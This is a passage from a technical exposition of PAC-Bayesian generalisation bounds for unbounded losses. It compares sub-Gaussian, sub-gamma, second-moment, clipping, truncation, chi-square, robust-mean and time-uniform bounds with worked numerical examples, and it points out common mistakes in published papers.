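Checking the condition starts with a fixed predictor θ, whose loss is a function of the random example. If that loss is bounded above and below, a quarter of its squared range is a valid proxy. If it has no upper bound, a proxy can exist only if E exp(tX) is finite for every t. The bound above also needs a single σ² that works for all θ.

**Absolute error with Gaussian noise** passes if the predictions are bounded. Let the label be g(x) + ξ, where the noise ξ is Gaussian with variance s² and independent of x, and let g and all the predictors take values between −B and B. For a given x, the loss |f(x) − g(x) − ξ| never changes by more than ξ does, and a standard result on Gaussian variables then gives it a proxy of s². The average of the loss over ξ still depends on x, but only through |f(x) − g(x)|, which lies between 0 and 2B. This average therefore varies over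 a range of at most 2B, which contributes a proxy of B². The two proxies add up to

σ² = s² + B².

With B = 1 and s = 0.5, σ² is 1.25. For n = 1000 and A = 14.6, the best λ is 153 and the penalty is 0.191. If the predictions are unbounded, B² is not finite.

**Squared error with Gaussian noise** fails. Even for a perfect predictor the loss is ξ², and

E exp(tξ²) = 1/√(1 − 2ts²) for t < 1/(2s²),

while for larger t the expectation is infinite. Squaring makes the upper tail too heavy, however small the noise. Such losses do satisfy a weaker condition called sub-gamma.

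**Cross-entropy** is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the true label. Whether it is sub-Gaussian, and with what variance proxy, depends on how small p can be. If p never falls below 0.001, the loss lies between 0 and 6.9 and has a proxy of 11.9. If p never falls below one in a million, the proxy is 47.7. If p has no positive lower bound, the condition may fail. For example, if p were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the loss would have an exponential distribution, and E exp(tX) would be infinite for t ≥ 1.

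The user can keep p above a minimum by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution. With ten classes and 1% of the weight on the uniform part, p is at least 0.001, so the loss is at most 6.9, and mixing raises the loss by at most 0.01. The user can then divide the loss by 6.9 and apply the exact form, which usually gives a tighter bound than the sub-Gaussian one. For an average training loss of 0.3, with n = 1000, A = 14.6 and the best λ in each case, the exact form gives 0.60 and the sub-Gaussian bound gives 0.89.

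### Why the sample does not reveal σ²

Guedj and Pujol call the sub-Gaussian assumption "hard or impossible to check in practice". Suppose a loss is L with probability one in 10,000 and otherwise zero. About 90% of samples of 1000 examples contain only zeros, so their sample variance is zero. The true risk is L/10,000, which is 1 if L is 10,000 and 100 if L is a million. A procedure given only zeros must return the same upper bound on the risk in both cases, so it needs outside information about L. For the same reason, estimating the variance on separate data does not solve the problem.

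The user cannot test whether an exponential moment is finite by averaging exp(tX) over the sample, because that average is always finite. It is finite even for squared Gaussian noise, where the expectation is infinite for large t.

The value of σ² therefore has to come from the design of the system or from knowledge of the data, such as a limit on the model's outputs or the documented noise of an instrument. Frey and colleagues likewise note that, because the data distribution may be unknown, PAC-Bayesian bounds often replace the exact exponential moment with a limit that holds for a whole class of distributions. The certificate is then only as reliable as the assumed σ². For example, a user who assumes σ² = 1 and picks λ = 171 accordingly would report a penalty of 0.171, but if the smallest valid σ² is 4, the penalty that the theorem supports at that λ is 0.427.

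### An upper bound needs only one tail

The definition of sub-Gaussian covers positive and negative t, but the proof used only t = −λ/n. An upper bound on the true risk can fail only if the training losses are too low, so large losses in the upper tail are harmless. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) states the theorem in this one-sided form, and its only condition on the loss is on E exp(λ[R − r]), averaged over the prior.

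For non-negative losses, this moment is easy to control. For every x ≥ 0,

exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2.

The two sides are equal at x = 0, and the right side minus the left has slope exp(−x) − 1 + x, which is never negative. Now let X ≥ 0 be the loss of a fixed θ, with mean R(θ) and second moment E[X²] ≤ M. Setting x = tX with t = λ/n and taking expectations gives

E exp(−tX) ≤ 1 − tR(θ) + t²M/2 ≤ exp(−tR(θ) + t²M/2).

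Multiplying by exp(tR(θ)) and combining n independent examples gives E exp(λ[R(θ) − r(θ)]) ≤ exp(λ²M/(2n)). This is the sub-Gaussian inequality with M in place of σ², so with probability at least 1 − ε every posterior satisfies

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λM/(2n) + A/λ.

The bound now covers squared error with Gaussian noise, which did not meet the sub-Gaussian condition. For a perfect predictor and noise of variance 1, M is E[ξ⁴] = 3, and the penalty for n = 1000 and A = 14.6 is √3 × 0.171 = 0.296. For the coin flip with success probability 0.02, M is 0.02, about a sixth of the smallest two-sided proxy.

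The user still has to know or assume M, and the example with the rare loss L also applies to M. But bounding the second moment is a much weaker assumption than bounding all exponential moments. A bound on the variance alone is not enough, because the second moment also includes the squared mean. If the user knows a lower bound on the loss, subtracting it first makes M smaller.

This asymmetry is well known in statistics. Shahar Mendelson's *Learning without Concentration* (2014) uses it to build a theory of learning with heavy-tailed squared losses. The analysis needs only a lower bound on an empirical average, which can hold even when no comparably strong two-sided bound does. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues present a PAC-Bayesian bound for losses with a bounded second moment.

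Recent work goes below the second moment. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, use the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + xᵖ/p, which holds for 1 < p ≤ 2 and becomes the one above at p = 2. With Mₚ as a limit on E[Xᵖ], the same derivation gives

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + (λ/n)ᵖ⁻¹Mₚ/p + A/λ.

This holds even if the loss has infinite variance, but the bound tightens more slowly as the sample grows. For p = 1.5 and Mₚ = 1, the penalty at the best λ is 0.35 with 1000 examples. Using a hundred times as many examples shrinks it by a factor of 4.6 rather than 10. In *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, Aminian (2026) derives PAC-Bayesian bounds with the same dependence on n under this kind of assumption. Eshima and colleagues conclude from Aminian's work that one-sided guarantees do not always require robust estimators,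 which replace the average to limit the influence of extreme values.

### Results that need the other tail

A lower bound on the true risk, or any two-sided bound on |R − r|, requires the exponential moment of r − R, which is large when a few huge losses inflate the training average. Eshima and colleagues note that finite moments alone cannot guarantee exponentially small probabilities here, because one extreme observation can dominate the average.

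Guedj and Pujol compare two-sided intervals for a mean with error probability ε. If only the variance σ² is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a half-width of σ/√n times √(1/ε), and no other interval around the empirical mean has a much better dependence on ε. For a sub-Gaussian variable, √(2 ln(2/ε)) replaces √(1/ε). When ε is one in a million, √(1/ε) is 1000 and √(2 ln(2/ε)) is about 5.4.

From this, Guedj and Pujol argue that no PAC-Bayesian bound can have the ln(1/ε) dependence at every confidence level if the losses are only known to have finite variance. Their argument turns a one-sided bound on the risk into a two-sided interval. This is reasonable if losses can have either sign, because the bound then also applies to the negated loss. It does not work for non-negative losses, for which the bound with M gives a one-sided guarantee with ln(1/ε) at every ε.

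The upper tail also matters for predicting how tight the bound will be. A very large loss in the sample raises ρ(r), which leaves the bound valid but may make it useless. Oracle inequalities, which compare the learned predictor with the best one available, therefore need control of the upper tail to hold with high probability. They don't need it to hold on average over samples, because the average of r(θ) over samples is exactly R(θ).

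### When the proxy grows with θ

So far, a single value of σ² or M had to hold for every predictor. In regression, predictors with large weights make large errors, so there may be no such value. The proof needs only a weaker condition, that the exponential moment is finite when averaged over the prior, as Alquier also remarks. But even this can fail for a simple model.

Take linear regression with squared loss. The label is θ*·x + ξ, where the coordinates of x are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and the noise ξ is an independent Gaussian with variance s². For a fixed θ, the error is Gaussian with variance

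R(θ) = s² + ‖θ − θ*‖².

Since r(θ) is an average of n squared Gaussians, its exponential moment has an exact formula:

E exp(λ[R(θ) − r(θ)]) = exp(λR(θ)) / (1 + 2λR(θ)/n)^(n/2).

For each θ this is finite, but as ‖θ‖ grows, the numerator grows like exp(λ‖θ‖²) and the denominator like a power of ‖θ‖. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ² in each direction has a density that falls like exp(−‖θ‖²/(2τ²)). The prior average of the exponential moment is therefore finite for λ below 1/(2τ²) and infinite for λ above it.

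With λ = 100, τ² must be below 0.005, so the prior has to put nearly all its weight on coefficients between about −0.14 and 0.14. This condition does not depend on the sample size. A prior with variance 1 requires λ < 0.5, which makes the term A/λ greater than 29 when A = 14.6.

With a narrow prior, the bound is large if the true coefficients are large. Suppose that the training risk equals the true risk. Moving the posterior mean from 0 to θ* lowers the risk by ‖θ*‖² but raises KL(ρ‖π)/λ by ‖θ*‖²/(2τ²λ), which is more than ‖θ*‖² because τ² is below 1/(2λ). The bound is smallest when the mean moves less than halfway to θ*, and even then it exceeds the noise variance by more than ‖θ*‖²/2.

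### Averaging the proxy under the posterior

The remedy is to subtract each predictor's own proxy before averaging over the prior. Let σ²(θ) be a one-sided proxy for the loss of θ, which for a non-negative loss can be its second moment. Define

U(θ) = λ[R(θ) − r(θ)] − λ²σ²(θ)/(2n).

Now E exp(U(θ)) is at most 1 for every θ, so its prior average is at most 1 under any prior. The rest of the proof gives, with probability at least 1 − ε and for every ρ,

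ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λρ(σ²)/(2n) + A/λ,

where ρ(σ²) is the average of σ²(θ) under the posterior. Predictors with huge proxies no longer matter unless the posterior gives them weight. The best posterior for fixed λ changes too. Its density relative to the prior is proportional to exp(−λr(θ) − λ²σ²(θ)/(2n)), so it avoids predictors with large proxies.

The cost is that σ²(θ) usually depends on the unknown distribution. In the regression example, the inequality ln(1 + u) ≥ u − u²/2 for u ≥ 0 shows that σ²(θ) = 2R(θ)² is a valid one-sided proxy. But R(θ) is the quantity that we want to bound. If the user knows s² and a limit b on ‖θ*‖, a computable substitute is

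2(s² + (‖θ‖ + b)²)².

With one coefficient, s² = 1, b = 1 and a narrow posterior near θ = 1, the substitute is about 50. If θ* is also near 1, the proxy 2R(θ)² is only about 2. For n = 1000 and A = 14.6, the penalty at the best λ is 1.21 with the substitute and 0.24 with the proxy. The difference arises because the user doesn't know whether θ and θ* point in the same direction. The best λ also depends on ρ(σ²), which is known only after training, so choosing λ again requires a grid or a guess.

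Sometimes the unknown risk can move to the left-hand side. For losses between 0 and 1, X² is at most X, so the second moment of θ is at most R(θ). Setting σ²(θ) = R(θ) and solving for ρ(R) gives, for λ < 2n,

ρ(R) ≤ [ρ(r) + A/λ] / (1 − λ/(2n)).

This bound is slightly weaker than Catoni's linearised form. In the running example, its lowest value is 0.292, compared with 0.2865 for Catoni's. With a training error of 2%, it gives 0.063, much lower than the Hoeffding form's 0.105, because the proxy is now small for predictors with low risk.

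One might hope to avoid proxies in the regression example by using the exact exponential moment, as Catoni did for the zero-one loss. The function that takes the place of Φ is (n/(2λ)) ln(1 + 2λR/n). It is concave rather than convex, so Jensen's inequality goes the wrong way in step 4 and there is no limit on ρ(R). For a single θ̂ drawn from ρ, step 4 is unnecessary, and with probability at least 1 − ε over the sample and the draw,

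R(θ̂) ≤ (n/(2λ)) [exp(2(λr(θ̂) + D)/n) − 1],

where D = ln(ρ(θ̂)/π(θ̂)) + ln(1/ε). This bound contains neither s² nor θ* and works with any prior variance. For n = 1000, r(θ̂) = 1, D = 14.6 and λ = 110 it gives 1.29. It relies heavily on the assumption that both the inputs and the noise are exactly Gaussian.

### Ranges that depend on the predictor

If inputs and labels are bounded, the user can often compute a limit on each predictor's loss without knowing the distribution. Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Unleashed*, base their bound on this. They assume a known function K(θ) such that the loss of θ never exceeds K(θ) on any example, though K(θ) may grow without limit as θ varies. With probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior then satisfies

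ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + (A + ln π[exp(λ²K²/(2n))])/λ,

where π[·] is again the average over the prior. (They write λ as a power of n.)

Their constant is larger than necessary because they apply Hoeffding's lemma to the interval from −K(θ) to K(θ), which has length 2K(θ). A loss between 0 and K(θ) has a range of K(θ), so K(θ)²/8 can replace K(θ)²/2. They also require the prior and posterior to have the same support, which is not needed for the proof by the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

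The paper's 2020 preprint, *PAC-Bayes unleashed*, works through linear regression with the absolute loss |θ·x − y|. If ‖x‖ is at most B and |y| is at most C, the triangle inequality bounds the loss by K(θ) = B‖θ‖ + C. For a Gaussian prior with variance τ² in each coordinate, the average of exp(λ²K²/(2n)) is finite only if τ² is below n/(λ²B²). With n = 1000, λ = 100 and B = 1, the limit is 0.1, or 0.4 with the smaller constant. This limit grows with n if λ stays fixed, unlike the limit for squared loss with Gaussian data.

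Haddouche and colleagues computed the bound on artificial data with 10 and 50 dimensions, to their knowledge the first time a PAC-Bayesian bound had been computed for an unbounded loss. Each input coordinate lay between −10 and 10, so B was about 32 in the smaller problem. At λ = √n, the prior variance must therefore be below 0.001. At half that variance, moving a single weight from 0 to 1 adds 1000 to the divergence. They acknowledge that the bound may not be tight. They also tried 9 or 17 values of λ and kept the one with the lowest bound. A union bound over these values would add ln 9 = 2.2 or ln 17 = 2.8 to A, but they do not mention this correction.

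Lemire Paquin and colleagues use the same idea for losses that change by at most ℓ times the change in the model's output. If the outputs of θ have length at most a(θ), then ℓa(θ) replaces K(θ). The factor of 1/2 is appropriate here because some of their losses can be negative and the range is 2ℓa(θ). They report that their complexity term grows with the square root of the number of dimensions for Gaussian priors, while the regression bound in the 2020 preprint grows linearly. They then convert the result into a guarantee for the single predictor at the posterior mean, which adds terms that measure how sharply the loss curves around it.

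Both papers average the exponential of K² over the prior, which is why the prior has to be narrow. Averaging under the posterior instead gives

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λρ(K²)/(8n) + A/λ

for non-negative losses. This works with any prior, and the user can compute ρ(K²) because K is known. Consider the absolute loss with ten weights, B = C = 1, n = 1000, λ = 100 and ε = 0.01. Let the prior have standard deviation 1, and let the posterior have standard deviation 0.1 and a mean of length 3. Then ρ(K²) is at most 16.2 and the divergence is 22.6, so the two penalty terms are 0.20 and 0.27. With the prior variance limited to 0.1, moving the mean by 3 would alone cost a divergence of 45, compared with 4.5 here.

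The prior average can give a tighter bound than the posterior average when the posterior favours predictors with unusually large K. But by the Donsker–Varadhan formula, λρ(K²)/(8n) exceeds the corresponding prior term by at most KL(ρ‖π)/λ, so switching to the posterior average adds at most a second copy of the divergence term to the bound.

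## What to do when the sub-Gaussian condition fails

If no valid σ² is known, the user can assume less about the loss, change the loss, or replace the training average with a more robust estimate. Most of these remedies change only step 1 of the proof, which bounds the exponential moment for a fixed predictor. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below use n = 1000, KL = 10 and ε = 0.01, so A = 14.6.

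### Sub-gamma losses

A loss X with mean R(θ) is sub-gamma, with variance factor v and scale c, if for every t between 0 and 1/c

ln E exp(t[R(θ) − X]) ≤ vt²/(2(1 − ct)).

With c = 0 this is the one-sided sub-Gaussian condition. A positive c allows a heavier tail of very low losses, which falls exponentially. Suppose a pricing algorithm's loss is minus the revenue from a customer, and revenue has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The left-hand side is then −t − ln(1 − t) for t < 1 and infinite for t ≥ 1, and it satisfies the condition with v = c = 1.

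The proof uses t = λ/n, so λ now has a ceiling of n/c. For a fixed λ below it, with probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior satisfies

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λv/(2n(1 − cλ/n)) + A/λ.

At the best λ, the two penalty terms sum to √(2vA/n) + cA/n. In the pricing example this is 0.171 + 0.015 = 0.186. The dependence on ε is still logarithmic, and the extra term, cA/n, shrinks like 1/n. The user has to know v and c.

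An upper limit on the risk of a non-negative loss seldom needs this condition, because the one-sided bound with a second moment applies. A lower limit needs it more often. For example, the square of Gaussian noise with variance 1 has a sub-gamma upper tail with v = c = 2, and the lower limit on the true risk is 0.271 below the training loss.

The usual mistake is to ignore the ceiling on λ. Above it, the middle term is negative. With v = c = 1 and λ = 1100, for example, it is −5.5. A certificate below the training loss is a sign that λ is too large. The ceiling depends on the units of the loss, because c has those units, so anyone who sets λ = n in a paper without stating them has probably not checked it.

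### What the sub-gamma bound says about Bayes' rule

The choice λ = n comes from Bayesian inference. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood −ln p(y|x,θ), then exp(−nr(θ)) is the likelihood of the training labels, so the Gibbs posterior at λ = n is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Its normalising constant Z is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. Bayesians use it to compare models.

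Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, built a bound on this link. Their Corollary 5 takes λ = n and c < 1, which gives

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + A/n + v/(2(1 − c)).

For the Bayesian posterior, the right-hand side equals v/(2(1 − c)) − ln(Zε)/n. A model with a higher marginal likelihood therefore gets a lower bound if v and c are the same for all the models, but this condition is easy to violate. With n = 1000, a marginal likelihood e²⁰ times as large lowers the bound by 0.02, and with c = 0, an increase of 0.04 in v cancels that reduction.

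The last term does not shrink as the number of examples grows. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) notes that the bound therefore does not converge, but still describes it as interesting for its link to Bayesian inference. However, the constant term comes from the λ used in the certificate, which can differ from the λ of the posterior. With v = 1 and c = 0.5, the penalty for the same Bayesian posterior is 1.01 when the certificate uses λ = 1000 and 0.18 when it uses λ = 157.

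The published proof also has a gap. Germain and colleagues define v and c by averaging over both the prior and the examples. They then multiply the exponential moments of the n examples as if each example had its own θ, although all n share one. For linear regression with squared loss, standard Gaussian inputs and a Gaussian prior of variance τ², they obtain c = 2τ², which permits any τ² below 0.5. But the regression calculation in the previous section shows that the prior average in the proof is finite at λ = n only if τ² is below 1/(2n).

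Because of this gap, the stated bound is false in this example. Suppose there is one coefficient, with n = 1000 and τ² = 0.1. Centering a narrow posterior at a large θ adds about 0.005θ² to KL/n, while the difference between true and training risk grows like θ²(1 − q), where q is the sample average of x². The bound therefore fails for large enough θ whenever q is below 0.995, which happens on about 46% of samples regardless of ε. The corollary is correct if the sub-gamma condition holds for each θ with the same v and c, but no such v exists in this regression.

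### Other limits on the exponential moment

A 2016 theorem of Pierre Alquier, James Ridgway and Nicolas Chopin leaves the exponential moment in the bound:

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + (A + G)/λ, where G = ln π[E exp(λ(R − r))].

It requires only that G be finite. Nobody can compute G without knowing the data distribution, so the user has to supply an upper bound on it. Lemire Paquin and colleagues do so with a separate range for each predictor. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) uses a tail constant that depends on the prior. Near the best prior width for a neural network, this constant is much smaller than the constants in the sub-Gaussian and general-tail bounds. The paper found that width by trying various values and keeping the one with the tightest bound. A certificate that uses such a search has to account for the search.

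A common way to bound G is to assume that some function g satisfies ln E exp(t[R(θ) − X]) ≤ g(t) for every θ. The penalty is then [A + n·g(λ/n)]/λ. Sub-Gaussian losses have g(t) = σ²t²/2, and sub-gamma losses have the function given above. The bound again requires λ to be fixed in advance, and the grids and rounding described earlier still apply.

Two newer results leave λ free. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues replace the complexity term A by

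KL(ρ‖π) + ln[eπ²(KL(ρ‖π) + 1)²/(6ε)], with π ≈ 3.14 inside the logarithm.

This bound does not require the divergence to be below n, unlike their version that rounds the divergence up to a whole number. *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, by Ioar Casado and colleagues, replaces A/n with [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/ε)]/(n − 1), and the resulting bound holds for every permitted λ at once. The table gives the penalties for a sub-Gaussian loss with σ² = 1.

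| Bound | Replaces A = 14.6 by | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| λ fixed in advance at its best value | 14.6 | 0.171 |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, any divergence | 20.9 | 0.204 |
| Casado and colleagues | 21.5 | 0.208 |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, divergence at most n | 22.5 | 0.212 |

At this sample size, the bound of Casado and colleagues becomes the tightest of the last three once the divergence exceeds about 14.

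Casado and colleagues also allow a different g for each predictor and average it under the posterior. For sub-Gaussian losses the penalty is then √(2ρ(σ²)[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/ε)]/(n − 1)), which removes the need to guess λ before knowing ρ(σ²). They show why this matters with three InceptionV3 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The variance of the test log-loss was 2.21 for the network trained with a penalty on large weights, 3.58 for the one without it, and 12.6 for the one trained on shuffled labels. A variance proxy is never below the variance, so a single σ² for all three networks must be at least 12.6. That makes the bound's penalty up to 2.4 times as large as one based on the best network.

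They derive a similar bound with M·ρ(‖θ‖²) in place of ρ(σ²), where M limits the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. This connects generalisation to the common practice of penalising large weights, but the bound is loose for the penalised network, which had a weight norm of 200. Even with M = 1 and zero divergence, the penalty with 50,000 examples is about 5, while a network with all weights at zero has a log-loss of only 2.30.

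People misuse these bounds mainly by estimating g from the sample. An estimated g can illustrate how networks differ, as it does in Casado and colleagues' work, but like an estimated σ², it cannot support a certificate. A σ² quoted to three digits with no derivation from the model's outputs or the noise is a telltale sign that it was estimated.

For some losses no useful g exists. If the revenue in the pricing example is lognormal, all its moments are finite, but E exp(t[R − X]) is infinite for every t > 0.

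### Clipping the loss

Clipping replaces the loss with min(loss, B). The user divides the clipped loss by B, applies the exact form of the bound, and multiplies the result by B. This requires no assumption about the tail and gives the same rates in n and ε as for bounded losses. But the certificate bounds only the average clipped loss, which may be far below the average original loss.

For cross-entropy, clipping means setting a smallest allowed probability p_min, with B = ln(1/p_min). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used p_min = 10⁻⁵ in their neural network experiments, which gives B ≈ 11.5. The table shows how B affects the bound for an average training loss of 0.3, using the best λ for each B.

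| Smallest probability | B | Exact form | Hoeffding form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 11.5 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.1 | 0.83 | 1.68 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 23.0 | 0.98 | 2.27 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 46.1 | 1.43 | 4.24 |

The range B grows only with the logarithm of 1/p_min, so squaring p_min doubles both B and the Hoeffding penalty. The exact form grows more slowly, because an average loss of 0.3 is a smaller fraction of a wider range.

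Unlike clipping, mixing in a uniform distribution changes the predictor, so if the user deploys the mixture, the certificate covers the mixture's actual cross-entropy. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1% uniform share gives B = 16.1 and may raise the loss by 0.01. A 10% share lowers B to 13.8 but may raise the loss by 0.105. The user has to fix the share in advance or choose it from a short list with a union bound.

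Three mistakes are common with clipped losses:

- The author takes B to be the largest loss in the sample. B is then an odd number such as 7.83, and it changes from one data set to the next.
- The author forgets to multiply by B at the end. With p_min = 10⁻⁵, the bound of 0.72 would appear as 0.063, below the training loss.
- The author presents the certificate as a limit on the original loss. A cross-entropy certificate that mentions neither p_min nor mixing is suspect.

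### Truncation with a tail term

To get back to the original loss, we can add what clipping removed. For every θ,

R(θ) = E min(X, B) + Δ(θ), where Δ(θ) = E max(X − B, 0).

In a thesis from 2006, Alquier combined this identity with a transformation of the individual losses. Let T(u) = −(n/λ) ln(1 − λu/n), and let r̃(θ) be the training average of T(min(X, B)), with B = n/λ. Since exp(−λT(u)/n) is exactly 1 − λu/n, the exponential moment in step 1 comes out as exactly 1, with no inequality. The rest of Catoni's proof then gives

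ρ(R) ≤ (n/λ)[1 − exp(−(λρ(r̃) + A)/n)] + ρ(Δ).

With B = n/λ, a single training loss at or above n/λ makes r̃ infinite, because T(n/λ) is infinite. If n = 1000, λ = 100 and the loss exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, then the cap is 10 and about 63% of samples contain a loss above it. The proof also works with any smaller B, and with B = n/(2λ) = 5 no example contributes more than T(5) ≈ 6.9.

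For a loss with an exponential distribution of mean 1, the truncated bound is about 1.19 on a typical sample, including a tail term of 0.007. The one-sided bound with second moment M = 2 is 1.24 at its best λ. If the user knows only M, the tail limit is Δ ≤ M/(4B) = 0.1, which raises the truncated bound to 1.28. Truncation is therefore worthwhile only if the user knows more about the tail than M. With a finite moment of order s, the tail term is of order (λ/n)^(s−1), and Alquier notes that it can then dominate the bound and slow its convergence.

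At least one online copy of Alquier's tutorial prints r instead of r̃ in this theorem. The difference matters when λ is large. For the same exponential loss, if λ = 300 and the training risk and true risk are both 1, the misprinted formula gives an upper limit of 0.94, which is below the true risk.

Dropping the tail term gives a finite bound on an unbounded risk without any assumption about the distribution. The example of a rare loss of unknown size showed that no such bound can be valid. A reader should therefore look for a statement of how large Δ can be and why.

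### The chi-square bound

If the loss can take either sign and the user knows only that its variance is at most κ for every θ, a bound of Alquier and Benjamin Guedj applies. It measures the distance between posterior and prior by the chi-square divergence χ²(ρ‖π), the prior average of (ρ/π)² − 1. With probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior satisfies

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + √(κ[1 + χ²(ρ‖π)]/(nε)).

The proof first uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound ρ(R − r) by √(1 + χ²(ρ‖π)) times √(π[(R − r)²]). The expectation of π[(R − r)²] is at most κ/n, so by Markov's inequality, π[(R − r)²] is at most κ/(nε) with probability at least 1 − ε. Because the proof bounds the square of R − r, the same penalty also gives a lower bound on the true risk.

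This bound loosens much faster than the sub-Gaussian bound as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, its factor √(1/ε) is 10, while the sub-Gaussian factor √(2 ln(1/ε)) is 3.0. With κ = 1, n = 1000 and a posterior equal to the prior, the penalty is 0.316, compared with 0.096 in the sub-Gaussian bound. At ε = 0.0001, the penalties are 3.16 and 0.136 respectively.

The χ² divergence is a greater obstacle, because 1 + χ²(ρ‖π) is always at least exp(KL(ρ‖π)). When KL = 10, 1 + χ² is at least 22,026 and the penalty is at least 46.9, compared with a penalty of 0.171 for a sub-Gaussian loss with σ² = 1. The bound is therefore usable only for posteriors very close to the prior.

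*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) gives bounds with both the chi-square divergence and ln(1/ε) for bounded, sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential losses. So the factor 1/√ε comes from assuming only a finite variance, not from the choice of divergence.

The chi-square bound can still be tighter when the loss is large on average but varies little. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) points out that a central moment such as the variance can be much smaller than the corresponding raw moment. For example, a non-negative loss with mean 10 and variance 1 has a second moment of 101. If the posterior equals the prior, the penalty is then 0.96 in the one-sided bound and 0.32 in the chi-square bound.

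You can check whether a paper has mixed up the two kinds of bound by comparing its results at two confidence levels. When ε falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and the posterior stays the same, the chi-square penalty grows tenfold. If a paper assumes only a finite variance but its penalty grows by a factor of less than 2, its ln(1/ε) term probably comes from a theorem with stronger assumptions.

### Robust averages

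In 2012 Catoni proposed an estimate of the mean that limits the influence of each observation. The version in Alquier's tutorial uses the function

ψ(u) = u − u³/6 for u between −√2 and √2,

which stays constant at ±2√2/3 ≈ ±0.943 outside that interval. The robust training risk r_ψ(θ) is s times the average of ψ(Xᵢ/s), for a scale s > 0. Losses much smaller than s count almost in full, and no loss counts for more than 0.943s.

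Matthew Holland built a PAC-Bayesian bound on this estimate in 2019. It assumes finite second and third moments and has ln(1/ε) in place of 1/ε. With M as the limit on the second moment, the penalty is

[KL(ρ‖π) + M + ½ ln(8πM/ε²) + N − 1]/√n,

where π in the logarithm is again 3.14. N is a ratio of two prior averages that contain the unknown true risk. If N were 1, the penalty for M = 1 would be 0.54. Alquier warns that N slows the convergence when the losses are not sub-Gaussian. At least one online copy of the tutorial also omits a square root from the scale, which should be s = √(nM/(2 ln(1/ε))). For n = 1000 and M = 1 this is 10.4, while the printed formula gives 109.

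Tying the scale to λ removes N. For every real u, exp(−ψ(u)) is at most 1 − u + u²/2. With s = n/λ and E[X²] ≤ M, it follows that

E exp(−λr_ψ(θ)) ≤ (1 − R(θ)/s + M/(2s²))ⁿ ≤ exp(−λR(θ) + λ²M/(2n)).

The remaining steps of the proof then give, for a fixed λ,

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r_ψ) + λM/(2n) + A/λ.

The penalty is the same as in the one-sided bound for non-negative losses, which *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) also derives. For M = 1, it is 0.171 at the best λ. The robust bound also covers losses that can be arbitrarily negative, and it requires no third moment. For non-negative losses, the robust average r_ψ never exceeds the ordinary average r, so the robust bound is at least as tight. With λ = 100, a single training loss of 100 adds 0.1 to the ordinary average but only 0.009 to the robust one.

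The robustness does not protect against a wrong M. Suppose the user assumes M = 4 and then finds a loss of 10,000 among the 1000 examples. Under that assumption, such a loss has a probability of at most 4 in 100 million per example, so M is probably wrong. Computing M after removing outliers hides this evidence. For a loss without a lower limit, the proof needs r_ψ, and using the ordinary average instead is another mistake. A paper that reports M but no scale s for such a loss has probably made this mistake.

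### Bounds for samples that grow

All of these bounds assume a sample size fixed in advance. Replacing Markov's inequality in step 5 with Ville's inequality gives a bound that holds for all sample sizes at once. A supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, is at most the current value. By Ville's inequality, if a supermartingale starts at 1 and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε.

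Maxime Haddouche and Guedj used this method in 2023 for losses with finite variance. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues report the theorem, it gives, for independent examples and in the notation used here,

|ρ(R) − ρ(r)| ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/ε)]/λ + (λ/(2n)) ρ(V̂ + V),

where V is the variance of the loss and V̂ is the sample average of (Xᵢ − R)². The logarithm of 1/ε is possible in a two-sided bound because the penalty is itself random. An extreme observation raises V̂ along with the training average. V̂ contains the unknown risk, but for non-negative losses V̂ + V is at most the training average of the squared loss plus its true second moment, so a limit M on the latter makes the bound computable.

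The guarantee holds only if the ratio λ/n stays fixed as data arrive, so λ must grow in proportion to n. With V = V̂ = 1, the best ratio for n = 1000 is 0.124, which gives a penalty of 0.247. At n = 100,000, the same ratio gives a penalty of 0.125, while the best ratio for that size would give 0.025.

Ben Chugg and colleagues proved bounds of this kind in 2023 under limits on exponential or ordinary moments. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues say these bounds also contain parameters that the user must fix in advance. Their own version assumes a finite second moment and needs no λ, but its penalty is 0.32 in the running example when the average squared training loss and its expectation both equal 1.

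Independent data do not require a supermartingale. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues assign a share 6/(π²n²) of ε to each sample size n, with π ≈ 3.14, so that the shares sum to 1. This adds ln(π²n²/6) = 14.3 to A at n = 1000, which raises the sub-Gaussian penalty from 0.171 to 0.240. They conclude that supermartingales remove only a logarithmic term here and matter mainly when each example may depend on earlier ones.

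The typical misuse is to stop collecting data once an ordinary bound reaches a good value. A sample size that looks unplanned, such as 1,374, together with a plain ln(1/ε), is a reason to ask how the author decided when to stop.

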